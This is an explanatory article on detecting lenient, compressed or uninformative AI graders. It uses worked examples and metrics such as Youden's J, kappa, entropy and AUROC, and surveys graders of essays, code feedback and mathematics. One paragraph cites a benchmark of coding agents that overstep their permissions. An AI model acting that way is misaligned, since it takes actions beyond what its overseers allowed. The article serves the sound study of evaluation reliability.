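# Detecting lenient or non-discriminating graders in panels of AI evaluators

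## What makes an AI grader lenient or uninformative?

An AI grader is a language model that scores or approves the outputs of an AI system, usually another language model. Researchers also call them judges, evaluators, autograders or validators. Developers use graders to compare models on benchmarks, supply rewards during training and catch bad work before anyone acts on it. Some graders approve nearly everything or give scores within a narrow range, so their verdicts carry little information about which outputs are good.

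People began using language models as graders because the alternatives are rigid or slow. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code, models and people. Code, such as a unit test that runs a program and checks the result, is fast and reproducible, but it can fail a valid answer in an unexpected form. Human experts give the most trusted verdicts and cost the most. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could grade 47 school essays in ten seconds for about $0.19. A non-expert human needed about five hours, at a cost of $300, and on average gave scores slightly further from the experts'.

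### Rubrics, panels and gold labels

A grader usually works from a rubric, which lists what a good output should contain and defines how to score it. In HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, each rubric entry has a criterion, a point value that may be negative, and a mark for whether the response met the criterion (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

In pointwise scoring, the grader scores one output alone, with a number or a pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks for a whole number from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise scoring, the grader picks the better of two outputs. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise scoring is central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scoring matters where the score has to be meaningful without a comparison, as in rubric grading or feedback to students.

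Uniform leniency doesn't affect pairwise comparisons, because a grader that adds a point to every output raises both by the same amount. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys' pairwise judgments recovered the intended order of quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. A grader built on GPT-5.4 also came closer to the attorneys' orderings when it compared answers than when it applied the rubric. A fair objection, raised in the survey, is that the experimenters produced the quality levels by prompting, so an answer was better or worse on every dimension at once, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover. Pairwise graders are also biased towards longer answers and towards answers in a particular position in the prompt.

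A panel is a group of graders that score the same outputs, and a rule for combining their scores. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed panels of different models to reduce the bias that any single model brings, and tried both the average and the maximum score as the rule. A more recent panel, in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), averaged the scores of three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Such panels are meant to make the graders' errors cancel out, an idea that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) traces to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which says that if every voter beats chance and votes independently, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows. Both conditions can fail. The nine graders in that study provided roughly as much information as two independent votes, and a grader that approves everything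 is wrong about every bad output, no matter how many other graders are on the panel.

Showing that a score is too high requires a reference to compare it with, such as a gold label. A gold label is a trusted verdict on an output, usually from human experts or from an answer that anyone can check. The hospital study compared its AI panel with 300 scores from expert panels and found the AI panel consistently stricter. Gold labels can also be wrong, and Dev and colleagues, who call expert grading the gold standard, warn that human graders make mistakes.

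### Four faults

Two properties of a grader matter most here. Severity is how low it tends to score outputs of a given quality. Discrimination is how strongly its scores respond to real differences in quality.

Leniency, or low severity, means scoring outputs higher than they deserve by roughly the same amount throughout. Under compression, better outputs still score higher, but the scores span a narrower range than the differences in quality warrant. An indiscriminately approving grader passes good and bad outputs alike and, in the extreme case, gives every output the same score. Noise is variation in scores unrelated to quality, so that two equally good answers get different scores. Most real graders combine several of these faults to some degree.

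Human examiners show the same faults, which educational measurement has studied since the 1920s. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) treats leniency, central tendency (a preference for the middle of the scale) and randomness as effects to estimate separately. Compression as defined above is closest to what the editorial *Rater effects* calls restriction of range, a narrow spread of scores anywhere on the scale. *Detecting Rater Effects with a Multi-Faceted Rating Scale Model* (1997) places harshness, centrality and randomness on three separate continua. This separation is useful because a lenient grader may or may not be able to tell outputs apart.

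### Five answers, four graders

Suppose five answers have gold labels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, and four graders score all of them.

| Grader | Scores, from the worst answer to the best | Mean | Correlation with the gold labels | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 0.97 | 0.8 |
| C | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.4 | 0.87 | 0.3 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | undefined | 0 |

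The slope is the average number of points by which the score rises for each extra point of quality. The correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, regardless of the line's height or steepness. Grader C has a slope of only 0.3 but a correlation of 0.87. The gold labels deviate from their mean by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and C's scores deviate from theirs by −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. The products of the paired deviations add up to 3.0. Dividing 3.0 by 10, the sum of the squared gold deviations, gives the slope. Dividing it instead by the square root of 10 × 1.2, where 1.2 is the sum of C's squared deviations, gives the correlation. C's narrow spread shrinks the numerator and the denominator together, so it has little effect on the correlation. D's correlation is undefined because the calculation is zero divided by zero.

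B is lenient yet informative. Of the ten pairs among the five answers, B orders nine correctly and ties only the top two. B therefore works almost as well as A for ranking answers, but not for deciding which ones reach a pass mark of 4, because it passes three answers when only two deserve it. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) illustrate the point in *Judging the Judges* with a very strict teacher, who marks everyone down but may still rank the students correctly. The ranking holds only if the same teacher marks the whole class. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) observe in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that two models of identical quality can get different ratings simply because one drew a harsher rater.

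Real graders can score far above or below humans, and correlation does not reveal these shifts. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, yet their correlations with those scores were 0.50 and 0.53. Llama was the only lenient grader of the twelve. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) likewise found that their three language-model graders scored below human raters on six of seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts rated on ordered levels. Leniency therefore varies by model and task, and the clearest evidence for it comes from pass-or-fail verdicts.

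Grader C has a respectable correlation but barely separates the answers. It gives a 4 to both the worst answer and the middling one, and all its scores are within a point of each other. Trained people can grade like this too. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, includes an examiner of German essays who used only the top two of four levels on twenty essays. A second examiner put eleven of the same essays on the second-lowest level.

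Sunkavalli's essay data also look compressed. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is an artefact of errors in the human marks. An essay in the bottom fifth is slightly more likely to have been marked too low, so any second grader will tend to place it higher. To get round this, Sunkavalli took English essays with two independent human raters, sorted them by one rater's marks and compared the models with the other's. Compression was still clear on two of the four essay sets, but it was absent on another and reversed on a set of long narratives. Compression therefore depends on the task as well as the grader, so testing a grader on one task doesn't establish whether it will compress scores on another.

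D's scores carry no information, because they would be the same if someone shuffled the answers. Graders this uninformative are rare, but some come close. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) asked fourteen models to validate AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of them approved over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A panel of language models was similarly lenient in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026). The panel flagged 1.7% of the pairs in a benchmark of paired sentences, although 5.5% were faulty. Even if every flag was right, it missed more than two thirds of the faulty pairs.

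Thakur and colleagues fitted a small model to graders of trivia answers that separates leniency from lack of information in pass-or-fail verdicts. The grader gives the right verdict with probability P, and otherwise answers "correct" with probability L, whatever the answer was. For Llama 2 70B, they estimated P at 0.66 and L at 0.99, which means it approves 99.7% of right answers and about 34% of wrong ones. The difference between the two approval rates always equals P (it is also Youden's J, a standard summary of such graders), so P measures how informative the verdicts are, while L determines whether the errors lean toward approval or rejection. GPT-4 Turbo did better on both, with P at 0.87 and L at 0.69. When P is zero, the verdicts are uninformative whatever L is. For example, a grader that passes 90% of both good and bad answers gives no information about which are good, even though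 it rejects some.

The table doesn't include a noisy grader. One that gave the five answers 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 would have a mean of 3.0, like A, and would use the whole scale. Its slope would be 0.3, the same as C's, but its correlation would also be only 0.3. C keeps the answers in order but gives them similar scores, while this grader spreads its scores widely and gets much of the order wrong. Both slope and correlation are needed to see this difference.

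Noise has more than one source. If a model gives the same essay different marks on different runs, averaging repeated runs will help. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, that kind of variation made up 7.8% of the total variance. Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove the 14.3% that came from particular models over- or under-rating particular essays, or the 16.7% that came from differences in severity between models. Consistency is also weak evidence that a grader is good, since Grader D would return the same five scores on every run and pass any test of repeatability.

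### How leniency becomes lost information

A lenient grader loses information when the scale has a maximum. Without one, adding a point to each of A's scores would give 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and subtracting the point would restore the originals. On a five-point scale the 6 becomes a 5, so the best two answers tie, as they do in B's scores. Larger shifts make more answers tie.

| Points added to A's scores | Scores after the cap at 5 | Pairs still separated, out of 10 | Slope |
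|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (grader A) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 (grader B) | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 4 (grader D) | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |

This is a ceiling effect. A simple subtraction can correct leniency, but once different answers get the same top score, the differences between them can't be recovered from the scores. The best answers merge first, which is a problem when the goal is to pick the best one. How much information a given amount of leniency loses also depends on the outputs. B separates answers of quality 1 to 4, but if every answer deserves a 4 or a 5, B gives only fives and can't be distinguished from D.

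Compression loses information in a different way, through rounding. A grader that scored the five answers 4, 4.25, 4.5, 4.75 and 5 would have a slope of only 0.25 but a perfect correlation, and stretching its scores would recover the original scale. If it had to answer in whole numbers and rounded 4.5 down, it would give the same scores as grader C. The mean does not show whether a grader has compressed its scores or shifted them upward. C averages 4.4, the same as the grader in the table that adds two points, but that grader still tells the three weakest answers apart, which C does not do.

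Some models give scores much closer to the top of the scale than others. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) plotted the 1-to-10 scores that several open-weight models gave to candidate solutions of research-level mathematics problems. The scores from two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were spread over much of the scale, while those from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models clustered near 10, especially the larger model's.

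### A weak grader or a good set of outputs?

A grader may give only 5s because every answer deserves a 5. If that had been true of these five answers, grader A would have given the same scores as D. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found this ambiguity in a set of news summaries that fifteen trained people had rated from 1 to 7. Most of the raters gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence, which could mean that the summaries were good or that the raters could not tell the levels apart.

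A near-perfect pass rate is sometimes expected. Anthropic recommends keeping a regression suite, a set of tasks that an AI system already handles, and says its pass rate should be nearly 100%. A grader that approves almost everything in the suite may be grading correctly, or it may be one that would approve anything. The results can't distinguish the two, because the suite contains almost nothing that should fail.

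Testing graders on outputs known to be bad separates the two cases. Thakur and colleagues ran a crude version of this test by submitting "Yes" or, in a separate run, "Sure" as the answer to every trivia question, which is always wrong. Some graders marked these answers wrong, but others, notably Llama 2 70B, approved a significant number, despite fairly high agreement with humans on ordinary answers. Passing such a test is only weak reassurance. When they sorted one model's wrong answers by type, GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of those that named the wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of those that were too vague to count as correct. A grader can behave like A on blatant errors and much more like D on subtle ones, so the test outputs need to contain the kinds of errors that the task actually produces.

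## Why can a grader that approves everything look accurate?

When nearly all the outputs are valid, a grader that approves everything is nearly always right, so checking its accuracy against gold labels can fail to expose it. Suppose that 4,000 outputs have gold labels and 3,700 of them (92.5%) are valid. A grader that approves all 4,000 makes 300 mistakes, so it is 92.5% accurate. A more selective grader that approves 96% of the valid outputs and rejects 25% of the invalid ones makes 373 mistakes, so it is 90.7% accurate. Anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the grader that never rejects anything. These numbers are close to those of the typical graders of programming feedback that Jain and colleagues tested.

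The selective grader rejects 223 outputs, of which 148 are valid. About two-thirds of its rejections are therefore mistakes, and it would be more accurate if it approved everything. Its rejections are still informative, because it is about six times as likely to reject an invalid output as a valid one.

Sensitivity is the share of valid outputs that a grader approves, and specificity is the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, combines the two:

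J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is also the approval rate for valid outputs minus the approval rate for invalid ones. The selective grader approves 96% of the valid outputs and 75% of the invalid ones, so its J is 0.21. J is 1 for a perfect grader and zero when the two rates are equal. It is negative when the grader approves invalid outputs at a higher rate than valid ones.

The table compares the two graders as the share of valid outputs changes.

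| Figure | Approves all, 50% valid | Selective, 50% valid | Approves all, 92.5% valid | Selective, 92.5% valid | Approves all, 99% valid | Selective, 99% valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.08 |
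| Correlation | undefined | 0.30 | undefined | 0.24 | undefined | 0.10 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

### Accuracy, precision and F1

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of valid and invalid outputs. When 92.5% of outputs are valid, specificity has a weight of only 7.5%. Approving everything beats the selective grader when more than about 86% of outputs are valid. The same thing happens when most outputs deserve the other verdict. For example, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) mentions safety evaluation settings where the answer to whether a model refused is almost always "no".

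Precision is the share of approved outputs that are valid, so it does not count the valid outputs a grader rejects. The selective grader ranks first, but only by 94.0% to 92.5%. For a grader that approves everything, precision equals the share of all outputs that are valid, so a high figure may reflect good outputs more than good grading. Precision also depends on which verdict the researcher calls positive. If the aim is to detect invalid outputs, the selective grader's precision falls to 34%, because only 75 of its 223 rejections are right.

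F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which in this context usually goes by the name of recall. Written in counts, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of valid outputs approved, FP the number of invalid outputs approved and FN the number of valid outputs rejected. The invalid outputs that the grader correctly rejects don't appear in the formula, so F1 favours the grader that approves everything, by 0.96 to 0.95. With invalid outputs as the positive class, the order reverses, and the selective grader wins by 0.29 to 0. Macro-F1, the average of the two versions, gets the order right in this example (0.62 against 0.48), though it still changes with the share of valid outputs.

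### Kappa and correlation

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the grader and the gold labels would match if each kept its own approval rate but the two were unrelated. For a grader that approves everything, observed and chance agreement are equal, so kappa is zero whatever the share of valid outputs. This is an advantage over accuracy and F1.

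Kappa can be low even for a grader that carries some information. Its numerator equals 2·J·x·(1 − x), where x is the share of valid outputs, so kappa shrinks towards zero as either valid or invalid outputs become rare. Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox or prevalence paradox. In an example from *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.41, while Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.85 on the same answers.

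Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users showing signs of psychosis, chose kappa over F1 because kappa is supposed to handle imbalance robustly. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK (twice the raw agreement minus one). Replacing kappa with these measures is defensible for checking whether competent human annotators agree, as in that study, but it is a bad idea for finding an indiscriminate grader. In the 92.5% example, the grader that approves everything scores higher (AC1 0.92, PABAK 0.85) than the selective one (AC1 0.89, PABAK 0.81).

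The paradox doesn't excuse a grader that misses everything. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rarer kinds. The paper attributes the low values largely to rarity, but rarity can only pull kappa towards zero. Kappa always has the same sign as J, so a negative value means that the grader flagged clean cases at a higher rate than actual violations. With so few violations, that could easily be chance, but the labels give no evidence that the grader can detect these two kinds.

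Pairwise verdicts have a milder version of the problem, because a guess between two answers is right half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 graders with human labels on three benchmarks. On RewardBench, where the better answer was equally likely to come first or second, GPT-5.4 had 94% agreement and a kappa of 0.88. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 38.6 points on average. Ties probably account for some of that gap, since the raw figure excluded pairs that humans called ties.

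In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, the phi coefficient and the Matthews coefficient are all equal for pass-or-fail verdicts, so a paper that lists three of them has one piece of evidence. The correlation is undefined for a grader that gives every item the same verdict. They advise marking such cases as not available and reporting the counts. Dropping these cases from an average without saying so hides the least informative results.

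### Figures that hide severity

On the 4,000 outputs, the selective grader makes 3,552 correct approvals, 75 correct rejections, 225 wrong approvals and 148 wrong rejections. Suppose another grader, on a different set of 4,000, makes the same numbers of correct approvals and rejections but has 148 wrong approvals and 225 wrong rejections. The first grader approves 77 more outputs than it should and the second 77 fewer, yet their accuracy, F1, kappa and correlation are the same. All four formulas treat the two kinds of error alike, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out, so none of them can distinguish a strict grader from a lenient one, but precision and recall together can.

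Correlation doesn't measure severity in graded scores either, as the Brazilian essays showed. Weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, is affected by differences in severity but doesn't show whether a grader is too lenient or too harsh. In Sunkavalli's data, two of Meta's models both had a weighted kappa of 0.38, but on average Llama 3.3 70B scored above the human marks and Llama 4 Maverick scored 40 points below them.

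A grader can have high correlation and accuracy even when nearly all its errors are in one direction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each short science answer for ten claims it should contain. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, its totals correlated at 0.92 with the gold totals, and only 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, which gives a J of about 0.90. Haiku was a good grader by all of these measures, but the same pass mark would let through more answers on its totals than on the gold totals.

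### J as the slope between true and measured rates

Developers often use graders to compare models by their pass rates, and J determines how much of a true difference survives. Let x be the true share of valid outputs from a model. TPR, the true positive rate, is the grader's sensitivity, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of invalid outputs that it approves (1 − specificity). The measured pass rate y is

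y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·x

The slope, TPR − FPR, is J. If the grader has the same error rates on two models, subtracting one pass rate from the other cancels the constant FPR term, so the measured gap is J times the true gap.

The selective grader has an FPR of 0.75 and a J of 0.21. If two models produce 80% and 90% valid outputs, their pass rates are 91.8% and 93.9%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to about two points. Making the expected gap twice its standard error takes about 100 outputs per model with a perfect grader and about 1,200 with the selective one. A grader that approves everything gives both models a 100% pass rate, so no amount of data can separate them.

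A faulty grader can still report a nearly correct pass rate. When 92.5% of a model's outputs are valid, the selective grader reports 94.4%, which looks accurate, but when only half are valid, it reports 85.5%. The reported and true rates happen to match near 95%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which graders overestimate weak models and underestimate strong ones, and shows that knowing a grader's sensitivity and specificity is enough to correct the error.

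A grader with a moderate J can still rank models well when the models differ greatly. In the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, Mistral 7B had an estimated J of 0.70, well below GPT-4 Turbo's 0.87. It put nine models, from small versions of Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, in almost the same order as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

### Balanced accuracy and the choice of grader

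Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1)/2. It is the accuracy a grader would have if half the outputs were valid. The selective grader scores 0.605, and a grader that approves everything scores 0.5. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it over J for reporting because people are used to a scale from 0 to 1. It always ranks graders in the same order as J, but readers have to remember that 0.5, not zero, means no information.

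One of their examples uses 1,000 outputs, of which 8.3% violate a safety policy. Violations are now the positive class, so sensitivity and specificity swap values and J stays the same.

| Grader | Violations caught, out of 83 | Clean outputs wrongly flagged, out of 917 | Accuracy | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63 | 133 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Second | 47 | 69 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

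The second grader scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 because its 64 fewer false alarms outnumber the 16 extra violations it misses. But the first grader has a higher J and preserves 61% of a true difference between models, compared with 49% for the second.

Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 scenarios to see how often this matters. Each had five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three graders with sensitivity and false positive rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. They used each figure to choose a grader, based on simulated gold labels, and checked whether that grader ranked the models best.

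| Figure used to choose the grader | Picked the best of three | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Ranking accuracy is the share of model pairs that the grader put in the right order. As violations became rarer in the gold set, the advantage of balanced accuracy grew and accuracy became the worst choice of metric. The exact percentages are less trustworthy than the order of the metrics, because the main text gives 800 gold labels and 200 outputs per model, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results. Half of the simulated graders were also worse than chance, which is unusual in practice.

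The simulation left out kappa and correlation, and correlation can be the better guide when data are scarce. J measures how much of a gap between models survives grading but not the noise in the measured rates, so a small lead in J is a poor reason to choose a grader. In another example from the paper, 20% of outputs are violations. One grader catches 25% of them and wrongly flags 2.5% of clean outputs, for a J of 0.225. Another catches 20% and never flags a clean output, for a J of 0.20. The first has the higher balanced accuracy. But by the same two-standard-error test, it needs about 1,030 outputs per model to distinguish a model with 15% violations from one with 25%, while the second needs about 770. The first needs more because its false alarms add noise. The second has the higher correlation, 0.41 against 0.35.

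### The limits of J

J weights sensitivity and specificity equally. A grader with sensitivity of 0.25 and specificity of 0.96 also has a J of 0.21, but it blocks three quarters of the good outputs instead of letting through three quarters of the bad ones. Which is worse depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake, so any report should give both rates alongside J. Zhu also advises giving them for each line of a checklist. In that study, five of 130 lines accounted for 25 of Haiku's 85 errors, so the developer could see which lines to rewrite.

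Estimating J also requires gold labels, including enough on invalid outputs. A random sample of 100 outputs from the 92.5% example would contain seven or eight invalid ones, and a specificity of 25% estimated from eight outputs has a standard error of about 15 points. Adding invalid outputs to the sample makes the estimate more precise, and it doesn't distort J, which doesn't depend on the share of outputs that are invalid. The added outputs should have typical faults, though, because J is lower when faults are harder to spot. GPT-4 Turbo, which caught nearly all the wrong names in the trivia study but only a third of the vague answers, would have a much lower J on a set of mostly vague errors.

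The most serious limit is that the grader's error rates may differ between the models being compared, in which case the FPR terms no longer cancel. Suppose two models each produce 80% valid outputs, and the selective grader approves 75% of one model's invalid outputs but 85% of the other's. Their pass rates are then 91.8% and 93.8%, a false gap about as large as the one a true ten-point difference produced. Such differences are hard to rule out. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a grader's scores were 0.33 points higher than human raters' for work done with GPT models and 0.15 points higher for work done with Claude models. The paper dismissed the difference because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that doesn't show that the two offsets are equal.

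High overall agreement does not protect against such biases. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between systems scored by biased graders. With pass-or-fail verdicts and a kappa of 0.81, conventionally called almost perfect, tests on the raw verdicts found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Checking for these biases requires estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model compared, which multiplies the number of gold labels needed.

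## How do ceiling effects and compression show in the raw scores?

Estimating J requires gold labels, but some faults are visible in the scores alone. The checks need only a table with one row per output and one column per grader.

Two of the measures are simple counts: the share of a grader's scores in the top category, and the number of categories it uses. Entropy measures how evenly the scores are distributed over the categories. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of scores in each category, then

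H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The Shannon entropy H of a grader's scores is zero if the grader always gives the same score and 2.32 bits if it uses five categories equally often. The tie rate is the share of output pairs to which the grader gives equal scores.

The last two measures compare graders with each other. Relative spread is a grader's standard deviation divided by the panel's median standard deviation. The slope is how many points a grader's score rises, on average, for each extra point in the other graders' mean. That mean excludes the grader's own scores, which would otherwise be on both sides of the comparison. Where human marks exist, they can replace the mean. The table gives all six measures for the graders of the five answers.

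| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the top category | 20% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Categories used, out of 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy, in bits | 2.32 | 1.92 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Tied pairs, out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Relative spread | 1.71 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Slope against the other three graders' mean | 2.58 | 1.81 | 0.49 | 0 |

B and C have the same share of top scores, although B is lenient and C is compressed. The other measures distinguish them. The slopes also put the graders in the right order, but A's slope is far above the 1.0 it has against the gold labels, because C and D reduce the variation in the panel mean used to compute it. Comparisons within a panel can't reveal a fault that all its members share. In a panel of four copies of C, for example, every grader would have a relative spread of 1 and a slope of 1.

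Most of these measures don't detect noise. The noisy grader that gave the five answers 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 has the same top share, entropy, tie rate and standard deviation as A, and only its slope is low. When the slope is low, a narrow spread therefore suggests compression and a wide spread suggests noise.

### What the checks find in real graders

Ties are common when graders score outputs one at a time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) took pairs of responses in which GPT-4 preferred one, and had other models score each response separately from 1 to 5. Llama 70B gave the preferred response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. A grader that guessed at random and never tied would do so in about 50%, so InternLM must have tied many pairs unless it usually scored the rejected response higher. On a 1-to-10 scale, the preferred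 responses often scored above 8 and the rejected ones only slightly less. The paper's explanation is that most responses seem strong when a model sees them in isolation.

Scores can also pile up below the top category. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared 33 grader configurations with workers' ratings. Llama gave almost everything an 8, while some other graders also gave 9s on the same scale, so Llama's share of top scores would not reveal the pile-up. The share of scores in the most common category, whichever that is, is a safer measure.

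Entropy can show whether a grader scores well on another statistic only because it always gives the same verdict. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures whether graders keep their verdicts when the prompt is reworded, and a reviewer pointed out that a grader answering "yes" to everything would get a perfect score. The revised paper therefore reports the entropy of the verdicts of all 25 graders. The lowest figure on any task was 0.88 bits, equivalent to a 70–30 split between two answers, so no grader was consistent simply because its verdict never changed. On a five-point coherence task, 13 graders used all five categories and 12 used four. The entropy figures also count answers such as "unclear", which some graders returned. It would be better to exclude these replies when repeating the check, because they raise entropy without distinguishing between outputs.

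Higher entropy does not necessarily mean better grading. A grader that flipped a coin would have an entropy of one bit, while a perfect grader of the 4,000 outputs in the earlier example, 92.5% of which were valid, would have an entropy of only 0.38 bits.

### The scale affects the scores

The same grader's scores can look compressed on one scale and not on another. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompt, the answers and the grader fixed and changed only the score range. It compared thirteen scales, including 0 to 5, 0 to 100 and unusual ones such as 0.74 to 1.48, then tested further ranges to find out what caused the differences. The main grader was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which scored 2,284 of its own answers to problems in mathematics, science, coding and other tasks.

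GPT-5-mini gave the top score to 78.9% of the answers on a 0-to-5 scale, 82.1% on a 1-to-2 scale, and 25.6% on a 0.74-to-8.74 scale. The answers were identical each time, so a rule such as "distrust any grader with more than 70% top scores" would flag the model on the first two scales but not on the third.

Scores depend on the scale partly because the model favours certain numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 to 58.5% of the answers. To compare scales, Kim and colleagues converted each score to its position between the minimum and the maximum, from 0 to 100. A 7.0 became 80, while a 5, the favourite score on the 0-to-5 scale, became 100. Averaged over six benchmarks, 81.5% of the converted scores were more than 10 points away from those on a plain 0-to-100 scale. An awkward maximum didn't always cause a large shift. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the model often gave 2.0, which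 is so close to the maximum that it converts to about 95.

These shifts did not necessarily make the grader worse at telling outputs apart. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score answers from eight models on two benchmarks, and the models ranked in the same order on all six scales tried. Even two models only two points apart on one benchmark kept their order. However, the six scales did not include 6.2 to 7.2, and a ranking of average scores is weak evidence of how well the grader separates individual answers.

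For individual answers, the study used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. It is 1 for a grader that always scores correct answers higher and 0.5 for one that gives every answer the same score. On two benchmarks with checkable answers, the 17 graders ranged from 0.696 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.934 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5-mini reached 0.913, so it still separated correct from incorrect answers even though it gave many top scores on the 0-to-5 scale. The study reports AUROC per grader, not per scale, so it doesn't establish whether an awkward scale reduces discrimination.

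Like correlation, AUROC ignores how far apart the scores are. Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC of 0.888 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.930. But on the 0-to-5 scale, converted to 0–100, Llama's average for correct answers was only 24 points above its average for incorrect ones, compared with 83 points for GPT-OSS. In this respect Llama resembles grader C.

### When high scores are deserved

None of the six measures shows whether high scores are deserved. GPT-5-mini probably deserved many of the top scores it gave itself, since the problems included mathematics that current models handle well.

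The Qwen3 graders' scores clustered near 10 on research-level mathematics, although *Judging What We Cannot Solve* gave them four correct and five wrong model-written solutions to each problem. A grader that gives most of these solutions close to full marks must be overrating many wrong ones.

Compression reduced discrimination less than the score distributions suggest. The AUROC was 0.69 for the larger Qwen3 model and 0.66 for the smaller, compared with 0.71 and 0.69 for the two GPT-OSS models, which used much more of the scale. One likely reason is that each grader scored every solution 64 times. An average of 64 whole numbers can take many values between 9 and 10, so two solutions that tie on most runs can still have different averages. The ties would remain in ordinary use, where each solution is scored once.

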